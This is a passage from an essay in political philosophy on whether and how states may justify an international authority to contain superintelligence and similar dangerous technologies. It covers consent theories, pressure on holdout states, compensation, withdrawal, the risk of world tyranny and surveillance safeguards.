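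Adding up lives gives the opposite answer from the case of the patient. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in six million more deaths. But if the delay lowered the chance of killing everyone by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about eight million lives on average. *Risk Ethics*, a reference article, calls this reasoning the collectivist principle, on which a benefit to anyone can justify a risk to someone else. The alternative, the individualist principle, requires the person at risk to benefit enough personally. It protects people from being sacrificed for others, but it again gives each person something close to a veto.

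**The world without the technology.** Many people think whoever wants to change things should have to justify the change. The Statement on Superintelligence takes this view, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell defends the statement in Hardin's announcement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But a containment authority would also be a change and would need justification too. Nuclear weapons already exist, so the same rule would put the burden on people who want to abolish them.

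A better reason for starting from a world without superintelligence is that governments can lift a mistaken ban but can't reverse an extinction. This reason doesn't depend on which situation came first. It supports a temporary ban with regular reviews much better than a permanent one, though it does little to justify the ban to patients who die while it lasts.

**A fair exchange of risks.** According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would let people impose risks on others as part of a fair system that benefits everyone in it. You may endanger me by driving because I may endanger you in the same way. This explains why driving is acceptable without everyone's consent. It also supports the objection of the Chandler residents, who carried the risks of tests that mainly benefited the company.

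Superintelligence might fail the same test. *The perpetual technological cage*, a post by someone who signed the Statement, argues that everyone would share the risk while the United States or China kept the benefits and stopped other countries from catching up, "with force if necessary". If so, most of humanity would get very little in exchange for the danger. Developers could answer that medicines and cheap software spread quickly across borders, but they would have to guarantee that sharing before taking the risk.

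### What people would have agreed to

Defenders of a world authority can also argue that people would consent to it if they thought clearly. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that without a government anyone could kill anyone else, so rational people would agree to obey a sovereign if others did too. Nuclear-armed states can also destroy one another, so perhaps each would rationally accept a common authority. Kirkus Reviews notes that Scarry uses Hobbes's contract to argue against the weapons themselves.

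Hobbes did not extend his argument for a sovereign to states. He thought that kings watched each other like gladiators, but that their subjects could still work safely behind the borders, so the lack of a world sovereign caused much less misery than the lack of a national one. Missiles that can reach any city within an hour weaken this argument. But states are also far less equal than Hobbes's individuals, so a powerful country may reasonably expect to do better without a sovereign above it.

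What imaginary, rational people would agree to also depends on the attitudes that a philosopher gives them. In John Rawls's version, people choose a society without knowing their place in it or the odds, and they pick the one whose worst position is best. In John Harsanyi's version, they know the odds and maximise the average result. Suppose that an uncontained technology brings a 95 percent chance of a life worth 100 and a 5 percent chance of death, worth 0. Containment brings a 98 percent chance of a life worth 80 and a 2 percent chance of life under an oppressive authority, worth 10. The averages are 95 and 78.6, so Harsanyi's method rejects containment. Rawls's method considers only the worst result, so it favours containment unless life under the oppressive authority would be worse than death.

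The bigger problem is that an imagined agreement binds nobody. Even if your neighbour would have sold you her car for $5,000 last week, you can't take it today and leave the money on her doorstep. A defender can fairly reply that imaginary consent shows only that an arrangement is reasonable, but then the case for the arrangement rests entirely on the reasons for it, since nobody has promised anything.

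Estlund's theory of normative consent tries to avoid this problem by basing authority on what people have a duty to agree to, rather than on what they would agree to. Everyone accepts that consent given at gunpoint does not count. Estlund asks why a refusal should always count, even when refusing is morally wrong. In his example, a flight attendant who is helping the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund thinks he can't escape her authority by behaving badly. If she sends him for bandages when he correctly thinks that water is more urgent, he should normally still fetch the bandages. He therefore has a duty to obey her, not just to help.

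A state that refused to join a vital containment agreement might be in Joe's position. Estlund says that cancelling a wrongful refusal to accept authority creates a duty to obey, but does not allow anyone to interfere with a person or their property. In the same way, someone who wrongly refuses to lend you a car has still not given you permission to take it. The holdout state might therefore have a duty to close its laboratory, but bombing the laboratory would need a separate justification, such as the danger to other people.

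It is also doubtful that states have a duty to consent to the proposed bodies. The flight attendant is trained, has no rival and takes charge only for a short emergency. A containment authority might last for decades under the control of two competing superpowers. Joe could reasonably hesitate if two attendants from rival airlines both claimed command and exempted themselves from the rules.

*Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that Estlund's theory cannot establish any political authority, and that even if it could, it would bind people to whichever procedure best solved the problem, democratic or not. Applied to containment, the theory would favour a council of experts over an elected body if the experts made fewer mistakes. Anyone who wants an authority that people can remove will need a different argument.

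### The state that protects its citizens' privacy

Bostrom considers a country that refuses to watch its citizens closely enough to stop one of them from releasing a plague that would kill billions, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. Even if the country is well run in every other way, he calls it a "delinquent member of the international community" and compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. He says other states would certainly have grounds for complaint.

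The comparison with a failed state is right about the danger but unfair to the country. A failed state cannot police its people, whereas this country has considered the method and objects to it for serious reasons. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed in his nuclear example, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A country whose courts refused to do that would be protecting something important.

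In Bostrom's example, constant surveillance or something equally effective is necessary by definition, but real governments would have to guess whether it was. If the refusing country offered another safeguard that protected its neighbours about as well, such as closing the few laboratories that could make the pathogen, the neighbours would have little left to complain about. If it offered nothing and the danger was as great as Bostrom supposes, its citizens' privacy would not outweigh billions of lives. Most disputes would fall between these cases, with each side doubting the other's evidence.

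A complaint is also much weaker than a right to attack. The other states could demand an explanation, close their borders to travellers from there or offer to pay for better laboratory security, all without claiming authority over that country.

### Russell and the Soviet Union

Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should use its monopoly on the atomic bomb to press the Soviet Union into international control, and should be ready to threaten war. He expected Stalin to give way. He thought a far worse war was likely later if nobody stopped the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

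Example numbers make the argument look powerful. Suppose that a war in 1947 would have killed 20 million people, a later one would have killed 500 million, and Stalin had a 70 percent chance of giving way to a threat. Threatening him would lead to six million deaths on average. Doing nothing would lead to more if the chance of the later war was above 1.2 percent.

But the calculation assumes that the threat would have ended the danger, either because Stalin kept his word or because the United States won quickly. Stalin could have signed and still built a bomb in secret. The United States was also far from certain to win quickly, and secrecy kept Russell from knowing how few bombs it had. The same calculation would also have given the Soviet Union a reason to strike first if it had gained a similar lead.

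Russell's policy would also have imposed a risk of death on millions of Soviet citizens who had no say in Stalin's decisions and could not remove him. Uncontained weapons are objectionable because they impose this same kind of risk. Russell admitted in a BBC interview in 1959 that you can't threaten a war unless you are prepared to have your bluff called. The threat might still have been justified on the grounds that it would save more lives, but not on the grounds that the people it endangered had consented to it.

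Stalin's signature would not have counted as consent under today's law either, because the Vienna Convention voids treaties obtained by force or threats that violate the UN Charter. During the 1969 negotiations, many developing countries wanted the rule to cover economic pressure too. Western governments resisted, and the conference condemned such pressure in a separate declaration without making it a ground for voiding a treaty. Force authorised by the Security Council does not violate the Charter, so the rule did not invalidate Iraq's 1991 acceptance of the Council's disarmament terms. An unauthorised threat of bombing might make a government shut down a data centre, but any treaty it signed as a result would be void.

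### How to justify pressure on a holdout

States can pressure a holdout in many ways. The more a method harms people who did not choose to refuse, the stronger the justification it needs.

| Method | Who mainly bears the cost | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Inducements | The countries that pay | An honest offer that the payers will keep |
| Limits on trade in the dangerous technology | Its buyers and sellers | A plausible danger, and the same limits for the members |
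| General sanctions | The holdout's whole population | Strong evidence, an unreasonable refusal, exemptions for food and medicine, and a clear way to end them |
| Sabotage | The project, and anyone the response harms | Strong evidence about that project, no milder method that would work in time, and little risk to life |
| Military force | People near the target, and possibly everyone | Near-certain evidence of an imminent catastrophe, no alternative, and Security Council approval or a valid claim of self-defence |

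Inducements leave a state free to refuse, so they fit best with state consent. They can fail if nobody trusts the offer. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia gave it security assurances in return. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Other governments now have less reason to give up weapons in exchange for security assurances. Generous offers also encourage states to start dangerous projects in order to be paid to stop.

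Governments need less justification for refusing to sell dangerous technology than for cutting off trade in general. A country that will not export AI chips or centrifuges is deciding what its own firms may supply. Refusing is more coercive if hospitals and power stations abroad need the same product, and it is unfair if member states keep using the technology they deny to others.

Sabotage may do less harm than sanctions. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without any known deaths, while the sanctions on Iraq hurt millions of people. But sabotage is secret, so voters in the attacking country can't judge it beforehand, and the target government may see it as the start of a war if it finds out. Sabotage therefore needs stronger evidence to justify it than a trade limit does, even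 where it causes less immediate suffering.

Counting lives sets far too low a standard for using force. If a strike would kill 1,000 people and the project might kill a billion, the strike would save lives on average even if the chance of disaster were only two in a million. Governments can easily persuade themselves that a rival's project is that dangerous. In 2003 the United States was confident that Iraq had forbidden weapons, and it was wrong. People from countries with no stake in the dispute should therefore examine the evidence before an attack, or soon afterwards if there is no time before it. The AI treaty drafted by MIRI's researchers provides for a review afterwards, but by a council whose two members may have carried out the attack.

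Powerful states can also escape punishment that weaker ones would face. In 2026 the US government was the most important one to reject international control of AI, and nobody can force the United States to join by military or economic means. A coalition that tolerated its refusal but attacked a smaller country for the same refusal would need to show that the smaller country's project was more dangerous, not just that the country was easier to attack.

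### Compensation for benefits forgone

Superintelligence might discover medicines or raise farm yields, and containment would delay those gains for everyone. Rich countries can wait more easily because they already have doctors and reliable electricity. Poor countries might need the technology more, though they did little to create the danger.

Endörfer argues that people who suffer severe harm from a risky activity deserve compensation for the full harm, rather than a small advance payment scaled to its probability, which Endörfer calls callous. Jeb needs help with a missing arm, and one-millionth of its cost would be useless to him. For a technology that could destroy civilisation, full compensation is impossible, since there might be nobody left to pay or receive it. Countries that lose income because of a ban are easier to compensate, which is another reason to prefer the ban when the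 dangers of banning and allowing the technology are otherwise close.

However, nobody can measure the actual loss from a technology that was never built. Negotiators would have to estimate it, so the kind of payment that Endörfer thinks callous for Jeb may be the only practical one here. The sums could be very large. Suppose a country with a $100 billion economy would grow 5 percent a year with the technology and 4 percent without it. Over ten years it would lose about $72 billion of income, more than thirty times what rich countries had paid all poorer ones under the Montreal Protocol by July 2007.

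Rich countries would probably never pay that much. They would lose income from the ban too, and they could fairly reply that the poor country also gains from not being destroyed. But if they insist on a ban, they should at least share what remains safe to use. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons expected help with civilian nuclear energy in return for giving up the bomb. An AI agreement could likewise guarantee poor countries cheap access to existing models and pay for the clinics and electricity they need to use them. It would be hard to justify asking a Malawian patient to wait for a cure while the countries that imposed the wait kept the best existing medical AI for themselves.

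Poor countries need a say in how long the ban lasts, even if they receive money and medicine. A country that gains little from waiting may judge the risk worth taking sooner than a rich country would, and another may want to wait longer. If the richest states alone decide when the technology is safe enough, they could lift the ban when it suits their own companies. Giving poor countries votes on renewal would make this harder and give them something to bargain with when promised payments arrive late.

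## Withdrawal, permanence and the danger of tyranny

A country that loses a vote on renewing a ban may want to leave the agreement. If it can leave, it can build the technology that the agreement was meant to contain. If it can't, its people live under an authority they have rejected, and their only consent to it is an old vote. Most treaties avoid this dilemma because the members who stay keep most of what they wanted. When Britain left the European Union, for example, France kept its trade with Germany. But where everyone's safety depends on the least careful state, one departure can remove everyone's protection.

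Arguably, people can remain bound by an agreement after they stop consenting to it. Locke thought that a person who expressly joined a political community was bound to it for as long as its government lasted, and a borrower can't withdraw consent to a mortgage after spending the money. But these examples involve people who agreed to be bound, and a containment agreement might bind people born a century later. Thomas Jefferson raised this problem in a letter to James Madison in 1789. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years, and he concluded that every constitution and law should then expire. People live longer now, so the period would be longer, but the objection still applies to an authority that nobody can ever leave.

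Withdrawals may be rare. Only North Korea has left the NPT since 1970. Member countries have belonged for a combined total of roughly 9,000 years, and one withdrawal in that time implies that a treaty with 190 members would lose one about every 47 years. But a single departure could do far more harm if the technology were an engineered pathogen. Withdrawals would probably also be more frequent if the technology promised great wealth, since most NPT members never wanted a bomb.

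### Ways to leave without building

A state could leave the supranational authority, giving up its seat, its votes and its share of the costs, and still be bound by the prohibition. International law already allows something like this. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty keeps any duty it would have had without the treaty, so leaving the Genocide Convention would not make genocide legal. The moral argument is similar, since a person who resigns from a neighbourhood association doesn't gain a right to store explosives next to the neighbours' houses.

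If inspections end when a state withdraws, the other states have only its promise to rely on, and the American consultants of 1946 put little trust in such promises. If inspections continue, the state remains subject to the most intrusive part of the agreement but has lost its vote. A better arrangement would let a people that distrusted one inspectorate move to another that met the same standard. Brazil and Argentina already have a second inspectorate alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency, a joint agency set up in 1991 in which Brazilian inspectors check Argentine nuclear plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. Being able to switch would give people a real choice about who exercises power over them, but they would still have to accept some inspectorate.

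The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members made it permanent, and states without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to make renewal conditional on faster disarmament. Fixed terms with regular renewal votes would have kept that pressure on the nuclear powers.

They would also have created dates on which the ban might end. If members voted every ten years on whether to renew the ban, and each vote had a 90 percent chance of passing, the chance of the ban lapsing within 50 years would be 41 percent. If it ended only after two failed votes a year apart, and the votes were independent, the chance would fall to 5 percent. Voters who say No once are likely to say it again, so the true figure would lie between the two. A fixed end date also rewards waiting. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let the main limits on its centrifuges expire after ten years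 and the cap on its uranium stockpile after fifteen, and opponents complained that Iran only had to be patient.

These votes have to be collective, because a country that could end its obligations whenever its own renewal vote failed would in effect have a right to withdraw.

**Long notice periods.** If a state needs a year to build a weapon once inspectors leave, three months' notice gives other states fifteen months of warning, and five years' notice gives them six years. The notice period matters most for technologies that somebody could build within days. But a state in a hurry can ignore the requirement, as North Korea in effect did in 2003.

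A long notice period can also protect popular consent. The United States left the Paris climate agreement on 4 November 2020, the day after an election that its president lost, and rejoined the following February. If the notice period had been a few months longer, the new government could have cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. A five-year notice period would include at least one election in most democracies, so voters could overrule a government that acted rashly. A people determined to leave would have to obey for five more years, but that is much easier to justify than making them obey forever.

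Members of a permanent authority could keep the power to amend its rules, dismiss its directors or abolish it by vote. Most democracies offer their regions little more than this. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that Quebec could not secede unilaterally, but that the rest of Canada would have to negotiate if a clear majority voted for secession on a clear question. A containment agreement could copy that rule and entitle a country whose people voted to leave to serious talks about easing its burdens or changing the ban.

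With this arrangement, the people of the world would consent together and no single people could refuse. Consent works the same way inside a country, so this is a reasonable standard, but it depends on fair votes. Under MIRI's main draft, Brazilians who disliked the rules would have no easy exit and no vote. For the most dangerous technologies, the best compromise seems to be a long notice period and a ban that outlasts membership, provided that all members can vote to end the ban. Every country would still be under some authority that it could not escape alone, so it matters a great deal whether that authority could become a tyranny.

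### Why critics expect despotism

Immanuel Kant wanted lasting peace between states but opposed having a single power impose it. In the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a peace maintained by an equilibrium of states "in liveliest competition".

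Scholars disagree about what worried Kant about a world state. Some think he was objecting only to one created by conquest. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that Kant thought most states had begun in violence but did not call them all despotic for that reason. On this reading, even a world state that everyone joined voluntarily would lack two things that restrain rulers. One is an attentive public, because decisions made for the whole planet are too remote from most people's lives to hold their interest. The other is foreign competition. Kant thought that rulers left their subjects some freedom because free subjects produced the wealth rulers needed to defend themselves against other rulers.

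Under a body with authority over only one technology, France and India would still compete for trade and talent, and could still defend themselves, while inspectors monitored their centrifuges. Public inattention is a bigger problem. Few voters follow what the International Atomic Energy Agency does now, and much of a containment authority's work would be secret as well as technical. Fang doubts that better communications would help much, because governments have more reason and more money than ordinary citizens to exploit new technology.

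The economist Bryan Caplan worries mainly about how long such a regime could last. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. Econlib (2008) quotes this estimate and his warning that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could be preparing a greater one. An earlier post on the chapter, Econlib (2005), records his observation that the main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao.

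According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes have ended because foreign powers defeated them or because successors did not share the founder's zeal. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its rulers might remove the other cause of collapse by using medicine to live longer and personality tests to choose loyal successors.

Caplan admits that his 5 percent estimate involves a lot of guesswork. Spread evenly over the thousand years, the risk would be about 0.5 percent in the first century. The estimate covers every path to such a regime, including conquest by one country, so it does not isolate the risk that a containment authority would add. An authority might even lower the total risk if it stopped a single state from using AI to dominate the others, but nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

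In an essay for the Cato Institute, Ilya Somin favours nearly open borders because moving gives ordinary people more control over their government than voting does. One vote almost never decides an election, but a family that emigrates gets a different government, so it has good reason to learn about the one it is choosing. Nobody could move away from a world government. Somin grants that such a government might open the borders between its regions, but many states have restricted movement inside their territory.

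About 304 million people, or 3.7 percent of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth in 2024, so this protection directly reaches only a small minority. It also helps those who stay, because governments that fear losing workers and investment have a reason to treat their people better. A narrow ban would weaken the protection only slightly, because people could still move from a harsh country to a freer one, though they would find the same limit on AI training there.

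Somin also argues that small yearly risks add up. If a democratic world government had a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, he says, the chance over a century would be 37 percent. The correct figure is 63 percent, which strengthens his argument; 37 percent is the chance that it would remain a democracy. At 0.1 percent a year, the risk of dictatorship over a century would still be about 10 percent. The same calculation applies to any permanent institution, which is why a containment authority should be easy to abolish once the danger has passed.

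Bostrom, whose hypothesis is the best-known argument for stronger global governance, accepts much of this. He warns that a world order with a "single point of failure" could end political progress if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured it, because the rulers might never allow an experiment that revealed a better way to live. States today can learn from one another's mistakes. East and West Germany, for example, shared a history until 1945, and by 1989 everyone could see that the West's system worked better.

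### Fear as a route to power

None of these arguments explains why anyone would submit to a world government in the first place. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks that fear of catastrophe would persuade them. He gave four lectures on the subject in September 2025, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* describes recordings of them. Thiel puts his case in terms of the Antichrist, a tyrant in Christian prophecy who he thinks would win power by talking constantly about the end of the world. The political argument doesn't need the prophecy:

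1. People would normally refuse to give anyone power over the whole world.
2. Since 1945 they have had reason to fear that technology will destroy them.
3. If they are frightened enough, they will accept a world authority that promises safety.
4. To stop dangerous research everywhere, the authority would have to watch everyone.
5. Nobody outside it could resist it, and nobody could leave.

In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), Thiel said that stopping anyone from programming a dangerous AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere", and that a world state would be like "East Germany with no escape". He thinks people worry too little about the danger of a world government because it is presented as the solution to all the other dangers. He does not deny that those dangers are real, but he objects that *One World or None*, the title of a 1946 film promoting international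 control of the atomic bomb, leaves no third choice.

*Voyages to the End of the World*, a 2025 First Things essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe, develops the idea through fiction. In the comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien attack that kills millions of New Yorkers, and the frightened superpowers form a world government. In the manga *One Piece*, a world government has ruled for eight centuries and suppresses technology that might threaten it. Thiel and Wolfe hope for a third way between anarchy and tyranny but do not describe one. Their second First Things essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (July 2026), is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI's views on the end of the world and adds very little about a world state.

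The third step is the most important, and there is good evidence for it within countries. Hitler used the burning of the German parliament in 1933 to suspend civil liberties and never restored them. Between countries, shared fear has usually led only to limited agreements, because each government feared the others as well as the weapon. Despite widespread fear after Hiroshima, governments could not agree on an authority over even a single industry. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. One dominant power might face less resistance, so Thiel's argument is more worrying if a single country leads in AI.

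His claim that too few people worry about a world state is also doubtful, at least in his own country, where most respondents to Ghassim and Pauli's survey opposed even a democratic and limited one. Even if people do neglect the danger, it may still be unlikely.

Critics have also attacked Thiel's motives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that the people Thiel fears are the ones who would regulate his investments. Lichtenberg reads an attack on regulators into the July essay, which never mentions them. But the criticism fits the lectures, where Thiel named Bostrom and MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky among those who want "world government to stop science". A financial interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but not to reject it. Lichtenberg makes a better point in arguing that calling regulators servants of the Antichrist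 prevents good-faith discussion of whether a particular rule is well designed.

Thiel's remedy may create the danger it is meant to prevent. Chua-Eoan (2026), in *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf*, finds it paradoxical that he fears a global empire yet favours a technological system to restrain evil. The theologian Wolfgang Palaver (2025), in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, also opposes relying on a political power to hold off the world state. A country strong enough to stop everyone else from forming a world government would be well placed to form one itself. Thiel seems to know this, because he told his audience that the United States was a natural candidate for both roles.

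In If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, MIRI's researchers argue that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, and that one more ban would no more lead to totalitarianism than nuclear arms treaties did. As long as cutting-edge AI needs large data centres, inspectors could monitor those and leave ordinary people alone. The researchers also want the ban to cover governments, so that governments would not gain a powerful tool by taking it away from companies.

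This is a good answer to Thiel's fourth step, because finding a building that uses as much power as a city doesn't require monitoring keystrokes. The comparison with arms treaties is weaker, because those treaties did not restrict what scientists could study or let a foreign official stop a company's work, as MIRI's draft would. Governments also tended to avoid arms treaties that would have needed very intrusive checks, so we can learn little from the record about how such checks would affect a free society.

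The answer also holds only for a limited time, since MIRI's researchers say that a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years. If their research ban failed to prevent this, the authority would have to give up the whole ban or start searching homes. Officials who wanted to prevent a catastrophe might choose the searches, and each extension of their powers could look reasonable at the time. An authority could become oppressive this way without any tyrant planning it.

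### Who would have to be watched

Bostrom describes how far surveillance could go in a sketch he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI examines what the wearer is doing and handling. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and hides names until an investigator needs them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government might use the system.

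Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, constant surveillance of the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 8.3 billion people, that is about $1.2 trillion a year, out of a world GDP of roughly $120 trillion. The $140 is a supposed future price, not an estimate of the cost today. It would be more than a fifth of the average income in Malawi, so rich countries would have to pay for poor ones. Bostrom thinks the system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

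Sorting real threats from false alarms may be harder than installing the cameras. If the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand each day, it will produce 8.3 million false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. If one person in a million is a would-be destroyer, there are 8,300 of them, so at most about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. If the system stopped 99.9 percent of these people, about eight would still succeed. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities but perhaps not eight engineered plagues, so even this much surveillance might fail against the worst technologies.

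Most dangerous technologies require nothing like it:

| Technology | What the authority would have to watch | Would it need to watch everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | The air, factories and trade | No. Governments can punish violators afterwards |
| Nuclear weapons | Mines, enrichment plants, reactors and stockpiles | No |
| AI that needs a large data centre | Chip factories, data centres and some researchers | No |
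| Pathogens that need specialised equipment | Laboratories, DNA suppliers and their customers | No, while few people have the equipment |
| AI that someone could train on a home computer | Home computers, or the research that would make this possible | Probably, unless the research ban works |
| Bombs or plagues from household materials | What people do at home | Yes, or something equally effective |

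Surveillance of everyone is relevant mainly to Bostrom's Type 1 dangers, which come from individuals and small groups. A milder version would put tags only on people listed as "individuals of heightened concern". That would leave most people alone, but it would miss anyone the police had no reason to suspect, and a government could add its critics to the list.

Bostrom's hardest question is when to build such a system, since it would take years to set up and there might be little warning. Governments could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later ruler would only have to switch it on. He argues that a careful project begun in calm times might still lower the risk of tyranny, because governments would not need to build a cruder system in a crisis. It might, but a frightened government could just as easily take over the careful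 system and remove its protections.

Something similar happened with much simpler technology. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept an excellent population register that recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative purposes. The German occupiers used it to find Jews, and about three-quarters of the country's Jews were murdered, a much higher proportion than in France or Belgium. Historians give several reasons for the difference, but the register clearly contributed. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) observes that almost any technology that can do something great can do something horrible in the wrong hands. This applies equally to systems for preventing disasters and to the technologies they guard against.

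It would be unreasonable to build the full system now for a household weapon that may never exist. Registering DNA suppliers and large chip clusters covers the dangers people can already describe, and it gives a future dictator far less to misuse than the full system would.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

A treaty can keep an authority's mandate narrow by limiting it to listed materials and activities and requiring every country to ratify any addition. An agency that may inspect computing clusters above a certain size has less room to expand than one that may do whatever "safety" requires. Broadly worded powers can be stretched a long way. In 1942 the US Supreme Court let the federal government use its constitutional power to regulate trade between the states to penalise an Ohio farmer for growing wheat to feed his own animals. Somin notes that central governments in federations tend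 to gain power over time, especially in crises. But fixed numerical limits go out of date, and an authority that needs 190 ratifications to change one may be too slow to contain a dangerous technology.

Courts can restrain a world body, though slowly, as long as governments obey the judges. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was on one of the UN Security Council's blacklists. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European rule that froze his assets, because he had had no chance to answer the evidence. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such complaints. The Council removed Kadi from its list in 2012, eleven years after adding him. Courts would have much less power over an authority with its own army, and they can't review secret evidence well unless somebody lets them see it.

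Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that it can operate only with permission from several independent parties. Suppose five officials each decide independently whether to give permission. Each has a 10 percent chance of approving an abuse and a 10 percent chance of refusing permission in a real emergency.

| Keys needed, out of five | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a justified action is blocked |
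|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three keys works well because it guards against both mistakes. But this assumes that the officials decide independently, and Thiel's point about fear gives reason to doubt that. If there is a 5 percent chance of a panic in which all five officials approve anything, the chance of abuse is at least 5 percent however many keys the system requires. The officials should therefore come from rival countries and institutions, so that they are less likely to panic about the same thing at the same time.

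An authority that keeps its plants, chips and stockpiles in many countries can't easily use them against those countries, because each host could seize what is on its territory. The consultants of 1946 planned to spread atomic plants for a similar reason. Dispersal protects against a tyrannical authority by making breakout easier for its members. It makes more sense for inspection offices and ordinary data centres than for stocks of bomb material, which the authority would do better to destroy.

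Inspectors often need an answer to only one question, so their access to other data can be limited. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began developing equipment that could measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a pass or fail, keeping the weapon's design secret. A similar device might confirm that a data centre had not trained a forbidden model while hiding everything else its computers had done. Sharing data can also prevent abuse. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests has more than 300 stations around the world and makes their data available to all its member states, so other governments can check whether a central office has invented or hidden an explosion. Recordings of people's homes, unlike data about the Earth's tremors, would not be safe to share this way.

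All five safeguards depend on someone outside the authority being able to resist when it breaks the rules. A court order is useless if nobody will enforce it, and a keyholder is not independent if the authority can arrest them. National governments are the most likely to resist, but they can do so only if they keep some power of their own.

### Restraint without a sovereign

The political scientist Daniel Deudney's account of security in *Bounding Power* (2007) centers on two dangers, violence from rivals when no one is in charge and violence from rulers when someone has too much power. He uses "negarchy" for an arrangement that avoids both, in which members restrain one another with no sovereign above them. He thinks nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to leave states unrestrained, but he favors mutual limits on weapons over a world state.

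His main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to make war on each other or conduct their own foreign policy, but kept their militias. The federal government had only a small army, so neither level could easily dominate the other. For decades this arrangement kept the peace among states that might otherwise have fought as European countries did.

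Arms control between the superpowers has sometimes worked in a similar way. Under a 1987 treaty banning their intermediate-range land-based missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived outside an American one in Utah for up to 13 years. The two countries checked each other without a world body having authority over either.

This model answers Kant, Caplan and Somin better than any single safeguard, because rival states still exist and people can move between them. It also suits two equally powerful countries that want to limit AI in large data centres. It works less well against individuals, since each government must still police its own population. If a government refuses, the others face the same choice between persuasion and force.

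Withdrawal is also a problem for mutual restraint. The United States accused Russia of breaking the 1987 treaty with a new missile, gave six months' notice and left in August 2019. Both countries were then free to deploy the missiles the treaty had banned. In the American union, the division of power that limited the federal government also protected slavery in the southern states. When eleven of them tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, the other states fought to keep them in, and the war killed at least 600,000 people. The militias meant to guard against federal tyranny gave the seceding states the beginnings of an army.
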